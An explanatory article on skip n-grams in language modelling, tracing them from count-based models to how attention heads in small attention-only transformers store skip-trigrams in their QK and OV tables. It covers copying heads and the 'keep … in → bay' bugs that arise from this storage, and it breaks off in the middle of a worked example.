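# Skip n-grams in language models and the attention heads that follow them

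## What is a skip n-gram?

A skip n-gram is a recurring sequence of n words, or pieces of words, with at least one gap where other text can appear. One example is "keep … in mind", which occurs in both "keep it in mind" and "keep the earlier warning in mind". In each phrase, the word "keep" makes "mind" much more likely after "in". The words of an ordinary n-gram, such as "in mind" or "the United States", are adjacent.

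Researchers counted skip n-grams long before neural networks took over language modelling, because the counts let a model use words from further back with little computation. Interest in these patterns returned with the transformer, the kind of neural network behind current large language models. Transformers contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) reports that some heads in a small transformer memorize n-grams and skip n-grams. This finding interests researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a network's internal numbers to work out how it computes its answers. A skip n-gram is about the simplest pattern a head could store that requires attention.

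### Tokens, next-token prediction and n-grams

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In older models a token is a word; in transformers, tokens are usually a mixture of common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. A model's vocabulary is the full list of tokens it can handle. *State space models can express n-gram languages* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of words and returns a vector of probabilities, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary and one more for an unknown word.

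Next-token prediction is the task of getting those probabilities right. It sounds narrow, but it covers whole texts, because the probability of a text is a product of such predictions. Reading the bar as "given",

P(keep it in mind) = P(keep) × P(it | keep) × P(in | keep it) × P(mind | keep it in).

Each of the later factors depends on all the text before it. A long stretch of text hardly ever occurs twice, so we can't estimate these probabilities by counting how often each continuation followed.

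An n-gram model gets round this by ignoring all but the last n − 1 tokens. A bigram is a pair of adjacent tokens, and a bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. A trigram is a run of three adjacent tokens, so a trigram model uses the last two. (The n includes the token to predict, which is easy to forget.) The basic estimate is a ratio of counts:

P(c | a b) ≈ count(a b c) / count(a b).

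Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, illustrates the flaw in this estimate with the phrase "party on Tuesday". If the training text has "party on" twenty times but never with "Tuesday" after it, the ratio is zero, which is too low. Smoothing methods fix this by moving some probability from sequences that occurred to sequences that did not, usually with the help of shorter n-grams. Kneser-Ney smoothing, which Goodman found best, scores a word by how many different words it follows rather than by how often it occurs, because a common word like "Francisco" may hardly ever follow anything except "San".

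Smoothing does not help with words outside the window. After "keep the earlier warning in", a trigram model predicts the next word from "warning in" alone. A 5-gram model uses "the earlier warning in", which still leaves out "keep". A 6-gram model would include "keep", but it could benefit fully only if its training text contained "keep the earlier warning in mind" word for word.

### Patterns with gaps

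A skip n-gram fixes the informative words and lets the filler between them vary. The most important case for transformers is the skip-trigram, written [source] … [destination] → [output]. The destination is the current token, the source is an earlier token, and the output is the next token. In "keep … in → mind", the source is "keep", the destination is "in" and the output is "mind". Other tokens can come between the source and the destination, but the output directly follows the destination. Skip n-grams in which an opening element requires a matching closing one, as "(" requires ")" and "neither" requires "nor", are called bracket patterns or Dyck patterns.

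Gaps come in two sorts. A fixed gap specifies the distance ("the word two tokens back was *brown*"), whereas a variable gap asks only whether the word occurred earlier, perhaps within some limit. In 2015 Shazeer, Pelemans and Chelba, in *Sparse Non-negative Matrix Language Modeling For Skip-grams*, used both. To predict "dog" in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", one of their features is

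[brown skip-2 over the lazy],

which requires "brown", then exactly two words of any kind, then "over the lazy". Their other notation puts an asterisk in place of the number, and a feature of that kind pools the counts from different distances. Pooling gives each pattern more examples to learn from, at the price of losing whatever the distance itself would have told the model. "Keep … in → mind" hardly cares about distance. A pattern such as "between … and", where the second noun tends to come soon after the first, may care rather more. *Multinomial Loss on Held-out Data for the Sparse Non-negative Matrix Language Model*, a paper of the same year on the same type of model, uses the spelling "skip-n-gram" and *Multinomial Loss on Held-out Data for the Sparse Non-negative Matrix Language Model* (2015) presents it as a simple variant of the n-gram.

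Allowing even small gaps multiplies the patterns in a text. *Paper Reading* (ericaaaaaaaa, 2022) uses the example "I hit the tennis ball", which has four bigrams: "I hit", "hit the", "the tennis" and "tennis ball". Allowing one skipped word adds "I the", "hit tennis" and "the ball". Allowing two adds "I tennis" and "hit ball", for a total of nine, which is every pair except "I … ball". With the same two-skip limit, the number of trigrams rises from three to ten. The limit applies to the total number of skips in a pattern, so "I … the … ball" uses both, one in each gap.

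| Patterns in "I hit the tennis ball" | Adjacent only | Up to 1 skip | Up to 2 skips | Any gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Triples | 3 | 7 | 10 | 10 |

Krasnoshtan (2019), in *On the number of k-skip-n-grams*, derives the general rule. A pattern of n words with exactly k skips spans a window of n + k words. The first and last words of the window must belong to the pattern, or else the window would be shorter, so the k skipped words lie among the n + k − 2 positions in between. A text of L words has L − n − k + 1 such windows. The number of patterns with exactly k skips is then

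(number of ways to choose k of n + k − 2 positions) × (L − n − k + 1),

and the total is the sum of this from zero skips up to the limit. For triples in the five-word sentence it comes to 1 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 10. In a twenty-word sentence the same sum gives 230 triples with up to four skips, against 18 ordinary trigrams. Without any limit the numbers soon become unmanageable. *Modeling Harmony with Skip-Grams* (2017), which applies the idea to music, puts a sequence of 20 events at 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 15,504 groups of five.

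### What the counts were good for

In *A Closer Look at Skip-gram Modelling*, Guthrie, Allison and colleagues (2006) tested whether those extra patterns make up for missing data. Language is so varied that even a huge collection of text lacks most of the word strings that people might write. The team extracted every skip-gram with one to four skips from a training collection and measured coverage, or how many of the ordinary adjacent n-grams in new documents appeared among them. According to ericaaaaaaaa, the training text came from the British National Corpus (100 million words) and the English Gigaword newswire collection (over 1.7 billion). The test documents included news reports and machine-translated Chinese newspaper articles. Pickhardt and co-workers, summarizing the result in a later paper, say that skipping often added more observed word combinations than a larger corpus did.

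Coverage is a weak test because it only shows whether a combination has appeared, while a language model has to estimate how likely the combination is. For example, the skip-gram "hit … ball" in the training text covers the pair "hit ball" in a new document, but the skip-gram's count may be a poor guide to how often "ball" directly follows "hit".

Perplexity directly measures how well a model predicts a text. It is the geometric mean of 1/p over the words of a test text, where p is the probability the model gave each word. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 words has a perplexity of 100, so perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words to choose from, and lower is better. The base-2 logarithm of perplexity is the cross-entropy, in bits per word. According to Goodman's conversion table, reducing cross-entropy by 0.1 bits lowers perplexity by 6.7%, and reducing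 it by one bit halves perplexity.

Goodman's experiments with skipping used up to 284 million words of business news. To show why skipping should help, he describes a model whose training text contains "Show Stan a good time" but not "Show John a good time". An ordinary 5-gram model finds no match for "show John a good", so it falls back on "John a good" and then on "a good", after which "time" is not especially likely. A model that can skip the name can use "show … a good", after which "time" is very likely. Goodman interpolated such skipping models with the ordinary 5-gram model by taking a weighted average of their predictions.

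The gains over the 5-gram baseline were small, at most about 0.1 bits in Goodman's graphs. They peak at around 10 million words of training text and then shrink, presumably because a well-trained 5-gram model leaves fewer cases where skipping helps. "We do not find these results particularly encouraging," he wrote. Skipping models limited to two context words gained more over their own trigram baseline, and on small training sets they improved on it by more than a full 5-gram model did. He also found that the word just before the one to predict is by far the most important, which fits the skip-trigram form, where the destination is always that word. Goodman reports a gain of 0.02 to 0.04 bits from adding a third skipping context to a model that already had two. Pickhardt, Gottron and colleagues (2014), in *A Generalized Language Model as the Combination of Skipped n-grams*, quote the same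 range as though it were the best total gain from skipping.

Pickhardt and colleagues got better results from the idea by applying it systematically. Standard smoothing shortens a context by dropping its most distant word first. If the most recent word is a rare one that makes the counts unreliable, it stays in every shortened context until no context is left. Their model drops each context word in turn, gives the resulting predictions equal weight, and repeats the procedure on the shorter patterns. They compared it with modified Kneser-Ney smoothing, then the standard method, on the same training and test sentences, using patterns of up to five words. Their model's perplexity on English text was 3.1% to 12.7% lower, and 25.7% lower with only 736 kilobytes of training text.

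So skipping helps most when the training text has too few examples of ordinary n-grams. It also seems especially useful when the training text doesn't match the test text. Onrust, van den Bosch and Van hamme (2016), in *Improving cross-domain n-gram language modelling with skipgrams*, found that skipgrams substantially reduced perplexity for models trained on general text and tested on another domain.

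These gaps are all at most a few words long. Shazeer and colleagues used longer ones, on a benchmark with about 0.8 billion words of training text. In their model, each n-gram or skip-gram present in the context gives each possible next word a weight, an adjusted version of the relative frequency with which that word followed it in training. The model adds up the weights and rescales them into probabilities. Their best version combined ordinary sequences of up to ten words with several kinds of skip feature, including one that skipped up to ten words to reach a single earlier word. They compared it with a recurrent neural network, the strongest type of language model at the time, which reads a text word by word while updating an internal summary.

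| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 5-gram with Kneser-Ney smoothing | 67.6 |
| Skip features without n-grams | 69.8 |
| Weighted average of those two | 56.5 |
| One model trained on skip features and 5-grams | 54.2 |
| Best skip model | 52.9 |
| Best recurrent network | 51.3 |
| Best skip model averaged with that network | 41.3 |

The third row best shows the value of skipping. Alone, the skip features did slightly worse than the 5-gram model, but averaging the two cut perplexity by 16%, so the skip features must have held information that the 5-grams lacked. The best skip model came within 3% of the recurrent network after a tenth of the training time (24 hours against 240), though with more parameters (33 billion against 20 billion). Their average beat both by a wide margin, which suggests that the network had not captured everything in the skip counts. This is not proof, since averaging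 two different models often helps whatever they contain.

### Why nobody can store the whole table

Thirty-three billion parameters is a lot for a model based mostly on counts, but a complete trigram table would have far more entries. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of the 2019 transformer GPT-2's, allows 2.5 billion different bigrams and 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10^14 trigrams. At four bytes an entry, the full trigram table would take up 500 terabytes. Almost all of it would be empty, because a corpus of 1.7 billion tokens contains at most 1.7 billion different trigrams, fewer than one in 70,000 of those possible.

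Skip-trigrams with a variable gap need a table of the same size, because they are also triples of tokens, but a text contains many more of them. A text of 1,000 tokens has 998 ordinary trigrams but 498,501 triples of the form [source] … [destination] → [output], if the source may stand anywhere earlier. The vast majority are coincidences that will never help predict anything. If the table also recorded the length of each gap, it would need 1.25 × 10^14 entries for every possible distance. Count-based models kept the table manageable by capping the gap and storing only the triples that occurred. GPT-2 small, a transformer with about 124 million parameters, has one parameter for every million possible trigrams, so it must store any such patterns it learns in a heavily compressed form, with many patterns sharing the same parameters.

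### Two confusing names

The word "skip-gram" is better known today from word2vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013. Word2vec learns a vector, a list of numbers, for each word. Skip-gram is one of its training objectives, in which the program learns to predict the words around a given word. Training adjusts the vectors until words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. Word2vec's skip-gram is a way to train word vectors, whereas a skip n-gram is a pattern in text. Even technical writers mix up the two senses. Krasnoshtan's introduction cites the word2vec paper as the source for skip-grams and credits them with producing good word vectors, but then counts the patterns in text.

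The term "multigram" is less common, and its meaning is less settled. In older work on speech and language, a multigram was a run of adjacent words of variable length, and a multigram model split sentences into such runs. Wang and colleagues use the word for a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps. Their multigrams are typically three or four tokens long and often have no gaps, so the term covers ordinary n-grams as well as skip n-grams. Evidence that a head handles multigrams in this sense therefore doesn't show that it handles gaps.

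### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector that represents that token. For "keep it in" there are three vectors, one per position. Each vector is the start of a residual stream, the running sum at that position. Later components read from the stream and add their results to it without overwriting it, so the components after them can read the updated sum.

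The components sit in layers, which run one after another. A layer usually has several attention heads, and these are the only parts that move information between positions. At the position of "in", a head gives a weight to every position up to and including that one, and the weights add up to 1. It then gathers information from those positions in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the stream at "in". If nearly all the weight falls on "keep", the stream at "in" then contains information about "keep", however many tokens lie between them. The head's QK circuit determines the weights, and its OV circuit determines how an attended token affects the prediction. Wang and colleagues write head 5 in layer 1 as 1:5. Both numbers start from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.

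Most transformers follow the heads of each layer with an MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layer, a small network that processes each position separately. Attention-only models leave out the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues studied two-layer attention-only transformers, and much of the work on skip n-grams in heads relies on similar models, because everything that reaches the output comes from either the embeddings or the heads. The drawback is that practical language models do have MLP layers, which may do some of the same work in other ways.

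After the last layer, the model turns the final vector at the current position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. (Heads use the same function to produce their attention weights.) Because of the exponential, adding to a token's logit multiplies its probability relative to other tokens. If a head raises only the logit of "mind", by 2, then "mind" becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to every other token. A head can promote a token without determining the prediction alone, because other heads add to the same logits, as does the direct path from the current token's embedding to the output, which can store bigram statistics.

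To find out which predictions depend on a head, researchers switch it off and see which ones get worse. In mean ablation, they replace the head's output with its average over many texts. The usual alternative is to set the output to zero, but later layers may rely on the constant part of the output, and removing that part can do damage unrelated to what the head does. The average keeps the constant part and removes only what varies with the text. Suppose a model gives "mind" a probability of 0.6 after "keep the earlier warning in", and 0.1 once a certain head's output is replaced with its average. The loss on that token, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, rises from 0.51 to 2.30. Searching for the tokens with the largest rises finds texts in which the head matters. It does not show how the head works, and a small rise is hard to interpret because another head may be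 supplying the same information.

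## How can one attention head store skip-trigrams?

An attention head stores skip-trigrams in two tables, one for its QK circuit and one for its OV circuit. The model's weights hold each table only as a set of much smaller matrices, and multiplying these together gives the full table. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic derived the two tables for the simplest transformer with attention, which has a single layer of heads and no MLP layer. They trained several such models, most with 12 heads, and searched the tables for skip-trigrams.

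### From weights to tables

A transformer with no attention heads or other layers has only an embedding matrix, W_E, which maps each token to a vector, and an unembedding matrix, W_U, which maps vectors to logits. The model is then just the product W_U W_E, a table with one entry for each pair of current and next tokens. At best, this table can approximate bigram statistics, for instance by giving "Obama" a high score after "Barack". A larger model still contains this product, where it is called the direct path.

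A head adds four matrices. The sizes below are for GPT-2 small, as listed by TransformerLens, an open-source library for examining transformers. Most models in the 2021 paper had the same widths, 768 for the residual stream and 64 for each head.

| Matrix | What it produces | Size |
|---|---|---|
| W_E | the embedding of each token | 768 × 50,257 |
| W_Q | a query, from the vector at the destination | 64 × 768 |
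| W_K | a key, from the vector at each possible source | 64 × 768 |
| W_V | a value, from the vector at each possible source | 64 × 768 |
| W_O | the head's output, from the values it has mixed | 768 × 64 |
| W_U | logits, from the final vector | 50,257 × 768 |

Let x_i be the vector in the residual stream at position i. In a one-layer model this is still just the embedding of the token there when the heads read it. For a destination i, the head gives every position j up to and including i a score, which is the dot product of a query and a key (multiply matching entries and add up the results):

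s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j).

Softmax turns these scores into the attention weights A_ij. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and applies W_O, so its output at position i is

W_O × (sum over j of A_ij W_V x_j) = sum over j of A_ij W_O W_V x_j.

W_O can move inside the sum because multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and then adding. All the heads add their outputs to x_i, and W_U converts the total into logits. The same rule lets W_U multiply each part separately:

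logits at i = W_U x_i + sum over heads and over j of A_ij W_U W_O W_V x_j.

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It replaces a chain of layers with a sum of separate routes from input tokens to logits, one for the direct path and one for each head. Each x is W_E applied to a token, so substituting the embeddings leaves only tables indexed by tokens:

- Direct[b, c], from W_U W_E, for current token b and next token c;
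- QK[b, a], from W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E, for destination b and source a (the ᵀ means that rows and columns change places);
- OV[a, c], from W_U W_O W_V W_E, for source a and output c.

Suppose the text so far ends in b. The logit of a candidate next token c is then

logit(c) = Direct[b, c] + sum over heads and over sources a of A(b, a) × OV[a, c],

where A(b, a) is the attention weight that the head computes from row b of its QK table. Three tokens appear in each head's term: a source a, a destination b and an output c. These are the three parts of a skip-trigram. The formula puts no condition on the distance between a and b, so it produces variable gaps without any extra machinery. The source can also be the current token itself, in which case the head contributes to bigram predictions. For that reason the direct path of a trained model doesn't hold exact bigram statistics, only the part that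 the heads leave to it.

The 2021 formula omits a scaling step. Standard attention divides each score by the square root of the head width, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out. For a head of width 64, this means dividing by 8, a factor that could instead be built into W_Q. The formula also omits layer normalization, which the trained models use to rescale each vector before it enters a component. Elhage and colleagues fold most of this operation into the neighbouring weights. At the final step, one scaling factor per position remains, and it multiplies the direct path and all the heads alike. These models add position information only to the queries and keys, so position can change where a head attends but not what it moves from there.

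### "Keep it in mind", with numbers

Take the text "keep it in", one head, and some invented table entries. In the row of the QK table for the destination "in", let the source "keep" have a score of 4, and let "it" and "in" have scores of 0. Softmax gives "keep" a weight of

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 56.6 ≈ 0.965,

and gives the other two tokens about 0.018 each. Now let OV[keep, mind] be 3, and let the entries for "mind" in the rows of "it" and "in" be 0. The head adds 0.965 × 3 ≈ 2.9 to the logit of "mind", which makes "mind" about 18 times as likely relative to any token whose logit the head leaves alone.

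That may still not make "mind" the top prediction. If the direct path gives "the" a logit of 5 after "in" and "mind" only 2, "the" starts out 20 times as likely. The head's contribution raises "mind" to 4.9, which makes the two almost equally likely. Another head that adds 1 to "mind" would put it clearly ahead.

In "keep the earlier warning in", if each extra word has a score of 0, the weight on "keep" falls only to 0.93 and the head adds 2.8 to the logit of "mind". In "turn it in", no token has a high score, so each gets a third of the attention. The logit of "mind" doesn't change, because the pattern needs an entry in both tables and none of these tokens has an OV entry for "mind".

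The QK table sets how much attention "keep" receives. The effect of "keep" on the logits is then OV[keep, ·] times that weight, whatever the destination token is. The same entry can therefore promote "mind" after "keep it at", where it doesn't fit. To justify studying the tables separately, Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which the model runs twice. The first run records every head's attention weights. The second run fixes the weights at those values, which makes the logits a weighted sum of contributions from the tokens. In a one-layer attention-only model, all the nonlinearity except layer normalization is in the choice of attention weights.

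### Five billion entries from 197,000 parameters

Each of a head's four matrices has 768 × 64 entries, for a total of 196,608 parameters. Each expanded table has 50,257 × 50,257 entries, or about 2.5 billion, so the head's two tables have about 26,000 entries for each of its parameters. This ratio slightly overstates how compactly the head stores the tables, because they also depend on W_E and W_U, which have 38.6 million parameters each, but all the heads share those two matrices. A complete one-layer model with 12 such heads has about 80 million parameters and expands into 25 tables with 63 billion entries in total.

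Generating the tables from so few numbers limits what they can contain. Everything that a head moves from source to destination passes through a value vector of 64 numbers, so its OV table has a rank of at most 64, and all 50,257 rows can be built as weighted sums of 64 rows. The QK table has the same limit because queries and keys also have 64 numbers. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) states these bounds for one-layer attention-only models, along with a bound of the model width (here 768) for the direct path. According to the same paper, the capacity of such a model depends more on the width of the value vectors than on that of the queries and keys. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes the restriction in terms of the residual stream, where a head can read from and write to only a small subspace.

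A head therefore can't keep 50,257 unrelated lists of outputs, one for each source token. It has to build every list from the same 64 vectors, so tokens with similar embeddings will get similar lists. This works well when similar words call for similar continuations, but otherwise it can produce entries that serve no purpose.

The low rank also makes the tables practical to work with. One full table takes up 10 gigabytes at four bytes an entry, so Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping the matrices in factored form. For the OV table, W_U W_O and W_V W_E together have only 6.4 million entries, and multiplying out a single row takes very little computation.

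### How to read a skip-trigram from the weights

To find what a head does with "keep", we can list the destinations with the highest scores for "keep" as a source in the QK table, then the outputs with the highest entries in the "keep" row of the OV table. Combining "keep" with a destination from the first list and an output from the second gives a candidate skip-trigram. Unlike ablation, this method uses no text.

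With 50,257 possible sources per head, one needs a way to choose which to look at. Elhage and colleagues published long lists of the largest entries for several models. Greg Schoeninger gives the rule for ranking the sources in these lists in his notes for a reading group at the software company Oxen.ai. A source's score is its largest QK entry times its largest OV entry times the token's frequency raised to the power 0.1. So a source ranks highly if some destination attends to it strongly and it has a strong effect on some output. Frequency matters little, since a token a thousand times as common as another with the same entries scores only about twice as high.

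Others can try the same thing on a public one-layer attention-only model included in TransformerLens. Its residual stream has 512 dimensions, and it was trained on 22 billion tokens, 80% web text and 20% Python code.

### What the heads contained

Most of what Elhage and colleagues found was copying, in which the output is the source token itself or something close to it. In one example, described in the online notes *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, the source is "perfect" and the destinations with the highest scores are "are", "looks", "is" and "provides". The output that gains most is "perfect" itself, followed by "super", "absolute" and "pure". So once "perfect" has appeared in a text, the head makes it more likely to appear again, mainly after words it could plausibly follow.

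Copying is useful because texts repeat themselves. The direct path can learn that thousands of words may follow "looks", and a copying head can favour those that have already appeared in the text. Elhage and colleagues regard this as a very primitive form of in-context learning, in which a language model adapts to the text it is given without changing its weights. They report that most heads in their one-layer models use an enormous fraction of their capacity for copying.

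The table below gives a selection of the skip-trigrams they published, including some copying ones. Several of the rows follow Schoeninger's transcription.

| Source | Destination | Output | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep | in | mind | English phrase |
| back | and | forth | English phrase |
| Israel | K | nes | "Knesset", Israel's parliament |
| Ralph | R | alph | a name split into two tokens |
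| lambda | `$\` | lambda | a Greek letter in LaTeX |
| nbsp | `>&` | nbsp | a non-breaking space in HTML |
| deeper indentation | shallower indentation | else, elif, except | end of a block in Python |
| open | , | rb, wb, r, w | opening a file in Python |
| `<tbody>` | `<` | td | a table in HTML |

Many of these make sense only with some knowledge of the subject. In "Israel … K → nes", the last two tokens begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing a puzzling skip-trigram into a search engine to see what autocomplete offers. The Python indentation pattern reflects how programs are written. A programmer who returns to a shallower level after an indented block has often just finished the "if" or "try" part of a statement, so "else", "elif" or "except" is likely to come next. The model can detect this from two tokens because its tokenizer, the program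 that divides text into tokens, merges a line break and the spaces or tabs after it into one token. If the tokenizer split whitespace differently, the model would have different skip-trigrams to learn.

The skip-trigram "Ralph … R → alph" also depends on the tokenizer. A word in the middle of a sentence normally follows a space, which the tokenizer attaches to the word, so " Ralph" is a single token. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark, there is no space. Less common words rarely appear there, and the tokenizer has no single token for them without the space, so it splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph". From the destination "R", a head can attend to earlier complete words that begin with R, such as " Ralph", and then promote the remaining letters. Elhage and colleagues observed heads that seemed partly to specialize in this. The behavior somewhat resembles induction,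 but it works only for words whose pieces the head has learned in advance.

A few heads don't fit the tables well because they attend mainly by position. One of the published examples attends either to the current token or to the one before it. This is possible because the models represent position with sine waves, so moving a fixed number of tokens along the text rotates that representation, and W_Q and W_K can learn this rotation. If a head always attended to the previous token, based only on position, its QK table would be irrelevant. The head would add OV[a, ·] for the previous token a, which is a pattern of two tokens that skips the current token's position. In practice, heads rarely attend so consistently to one position. In a different model, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found that even the second-layer head with the strongest previous-token behaviour put only around 60%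 of its attention on the previous token.

### Counting the copying heads

To support the impression that most heads copy, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the OV table. An eigenvector of the table is a mixture of tokens whose effect on the logits is the same mixture multiplied by a number, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of the tokens in it.

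Suppose a vocabulary has only two words, "cat" and "dog", and attending to either one raises its own logit by 2 and the other's by 1. Attending to one "cat" and one "dog" together raises both logits by 3, so "cat" plus "dog" is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. The other eigenvector is "cat" minus "dog", with eigenvalue 1. If each word instead raises only the other's logit, by 2, the eigenvalues are 2 and −2. The negative eigenvalue shows that the head swaps the words rather than copying them. In a real table, the eigenvectors mix thousands of tokens with positive and negative signs. One with a positive eigenvalue might contrast singular words with plural ones, so that attending to either group raises that group's logits and lowers the other's.

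In a random table, positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common, and many are complex, so a strong excess of positive ones would be unlikely by chance. By this measure, 10 out of 12 heads were "significantly copying", which agreed with what the team saw when reading the tables. The computation is also fast, because a table of rank 64 has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues, and one can get them from a 64 × 64 matrix.

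Elhage and colleagues call the measure imperfect. Suppose "cat" lowers its own logit by 1 and that of "dog" by 4, while "dog" raises the logit of "cat" by 2 and its own by 5. Both eigenvalues, 1 and 3, are positive, even though "cat" lowers its own logit. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal of the table, which holds each token's effect on itself (here −1 + 5 = 4). Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee that tokens raise their own logits on average, but not that every token does.

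The team considered other measures, such as the diagonal entries, or how often a token raises its own probability more than any other token's. These also indicated copying, but none seemed fully robust, partly because copying has no sharp boundary. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy the gender, number or tense of nearby words rather than a particular token, which helps predict pronouns and verb endings.

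The count covers only the OV table. It doesn't depend on which tokens the head attends to in real text, or on how much the copying improves predictions. It also doesn't rule out other skip-trigrams in the same heads, since a table that copies on average can still hold many like "keep … in → mind".

### Why a large entry can mislead

The most awkward problem with reading the tables is that QK scores from different destinations are not comparable. Softmax compares a destination's scores only with one another, so adding the same amount to all of them does not change the attention. In the example above, "keep" had a score of 4 from "in" while the other tokens had 0, and it received 96.5% of the attention. If every token had a score of 10 from "at", the score for "keep" would be much higher, but it would receive just a third of the attention in a three-token text. Listing the top destinations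 for a given source requires comparing scores across destinations, and Elhage and colleagues knew of no clearly right way to normalize them. Some destinations may be in the catalogue because their scores are generally high.

Small entries can also be misleading. If two heads could both learn "keep … in → mind", only one of them may learn it, so a zero in the other head's table doesn't show whether the pattern matters to the model. Similarly, when two variables in a regression carry much the same information, the weight could fall on either.

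The published examples are also curated, as the paper says. The full lists of largest entries guard against the worst cherry-picking, but an entry can top a list without ever affecting a prediction on real text. A later Anthropic study, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured how often large entries matter in a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The study expanded 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million entries, including those in QK and OV tables, and estimated how each entry affects the model's output. For a sample of entries, it also measured whether removing each one made predictions better or worse.

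Helpful and harmful entries occurred at every size. In the direct path, the largest entry for the current token "IN" promoted "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training text. This seems to be a by-product of storing so many entries in so few parameters. Size is still some guide, because the largest entries were sometimes the useful ones, as with a component that responds to Chinese text. When the researchers instead ranked the entries for "IN" by their effect on the output, "utions" dropped out of the top places and "E", which completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", rose to second. That ranking can't be computed from the weights alone, so the researchers had to estimate the effects over about 537 million tokens of training text.

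## Is a one-layer transformer only a table of skip-trigrams?

A one-layer attention-only transformer is not quite a table of skip-trigrams. A complete table would have a separate entry for every combination of source, destination and output. The model's heads can't produce every such table, because each head builds its entries by multiplying two smaller tables. They can also do things that no such table can, because the effect of one source token depends on which other tokens are in the text. Elhage and colleagues describe these models as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models, which is a good first description but can mislead anyone who tries to predict a model's behaviour from its weights.

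### How "keep in mind" leads to "keep in bay"

For source a, destination b and output c, a head contributes a product:

f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c).

Here f₁ is the attention weight and f₂ is the OV entry. Neither factor depends on both b and c, so the head cannot match a particular output to a particular destination. If one head promotes both "keep … in → mind" and "keep … at → bay", it must also promote "keep … in → bay" and "keep … at → mind". Elhage and colleagues call these unwanted patterns bugs and found them to be very common in the expanded weights of their models.

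In the "keep it in" example, "keep" receives 0.965 of the attention. Suppose it receives the same weight in "keep it at", and that OV[keep, mind] and OV[keep, bay] are both 3. The head then adds about 2.9 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay", whether the last token is "in" or "at".

| Destination | Head adds to "mind" | Head adds to "bay" | Wanted for "mind" | Wanted for "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
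| in | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| at | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |

Adjusting the entries doesn't solve the problem. If the head attends to "keep" half as much from "at", both numbers in the bottom row halve. If OV[keep, bay] is smaller, both numbers for "bay" shrink. One row is always a multiple of the other, so the table has rank one, but the wanted table has rank two. In a two-by-two table of rank one, the two diagonals have equal products. So if both wanted entries are 2.9, the unwanted ones must multiply to about 8.4, and making one of them smaller makes the other larger.

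This limit is separate from the rank limit of 64 set by a head's width. It applies to each source by itself, so a wider head would still have it.

Copying is not harmed by this, because if "perfect" makes "perfect" more likely after "are", "looks" and "is", every combination is acceptable. This may partly explain why copying takes up so much of these models, though nobody has tested that. The results are stranger when the tokenizer splits words. If a head stores "Ralph … R → alph" and, because of Ralph Waldo Emerson, "Ralph … W → aldo", it will also promote "Raldo" and "Walph". One published example involves QCanvas, a class in the Qt programming library, and another involves what is probably the name of the writer Catherine Lloyd Burns.

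A bug of this kind can still have little effect on the loss. Suppose that after "in", the direct path gives "the" a logit of 5, "mind" 2 and "bay" −1, and ignore all other tokens. Without the head, "mind" has a probability of 4.7%. The head raises "mind" to 46.4% and "bay" from 0.2% to 2.3%. If it could promote "mind" alone, "mind" would reach 47.4%. When the next token is "mind", the head reduces the loss by about 2.28, and the bug adds back only 0.02. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the model benefits on balance, and with these numbers it clearly does.

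### Two ways to repair it

One fix is to use a second head. Head 0 can attend to "keep" from "in" and promote "mind", while head 1 attends to "keep" from "at" and promotes "bay". Each head produces a table of rank one, but their sum has rank two and can match the wanted table. Alternatively, one head could promote "bay" after both "in" and "at", while the other attends to "keep" only from "in", where it promotes "mind" and cancels the increase for "bay".

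Each extra head raises the maximum rank for a given source by one, so the maximum for a model with 12 heads is 12. A source word with more than 12 unrelated destination-and-output pairings would still produce some bugs. In practice the limit is probably tighter, because thousands of other source words use the same heads, and a way of dividing pairings among the heads that suits "keep" may not suit them.

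The other repair uses the direct path, which does have an entry for each pair of destination and output. Lowering Direct[in, bay] by 2.9 cancels the unwanted increase when "keep" is in the text. But the direct path depends only on the current token, so the correction also applies when "keep" is absent. It then makes "bay" 18 times too unlikely after "in" in phrases such as "the patient in bay four".

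With the logits above, the full correction reduces the average loss by about 0.018 where "keep" has occurred and increases it by about 0.005 where it hasn't. It therefore lowers the overall loss only if "keep" precedes at least a fifth of the occurrences of "in". The real proportion is surely much lower, so training would produce only a small correction and leave most of the bug in place.

### Sources compete for attention

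Attention weights add up to 1, and so far "keep" has had only a few other tokens to share them with. Give "keep" a score of 4 from "in" and let 52 other tokens have scores of 0. Its weight is then

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 52) = 54.6 / 106.6 ≈ 0.51,

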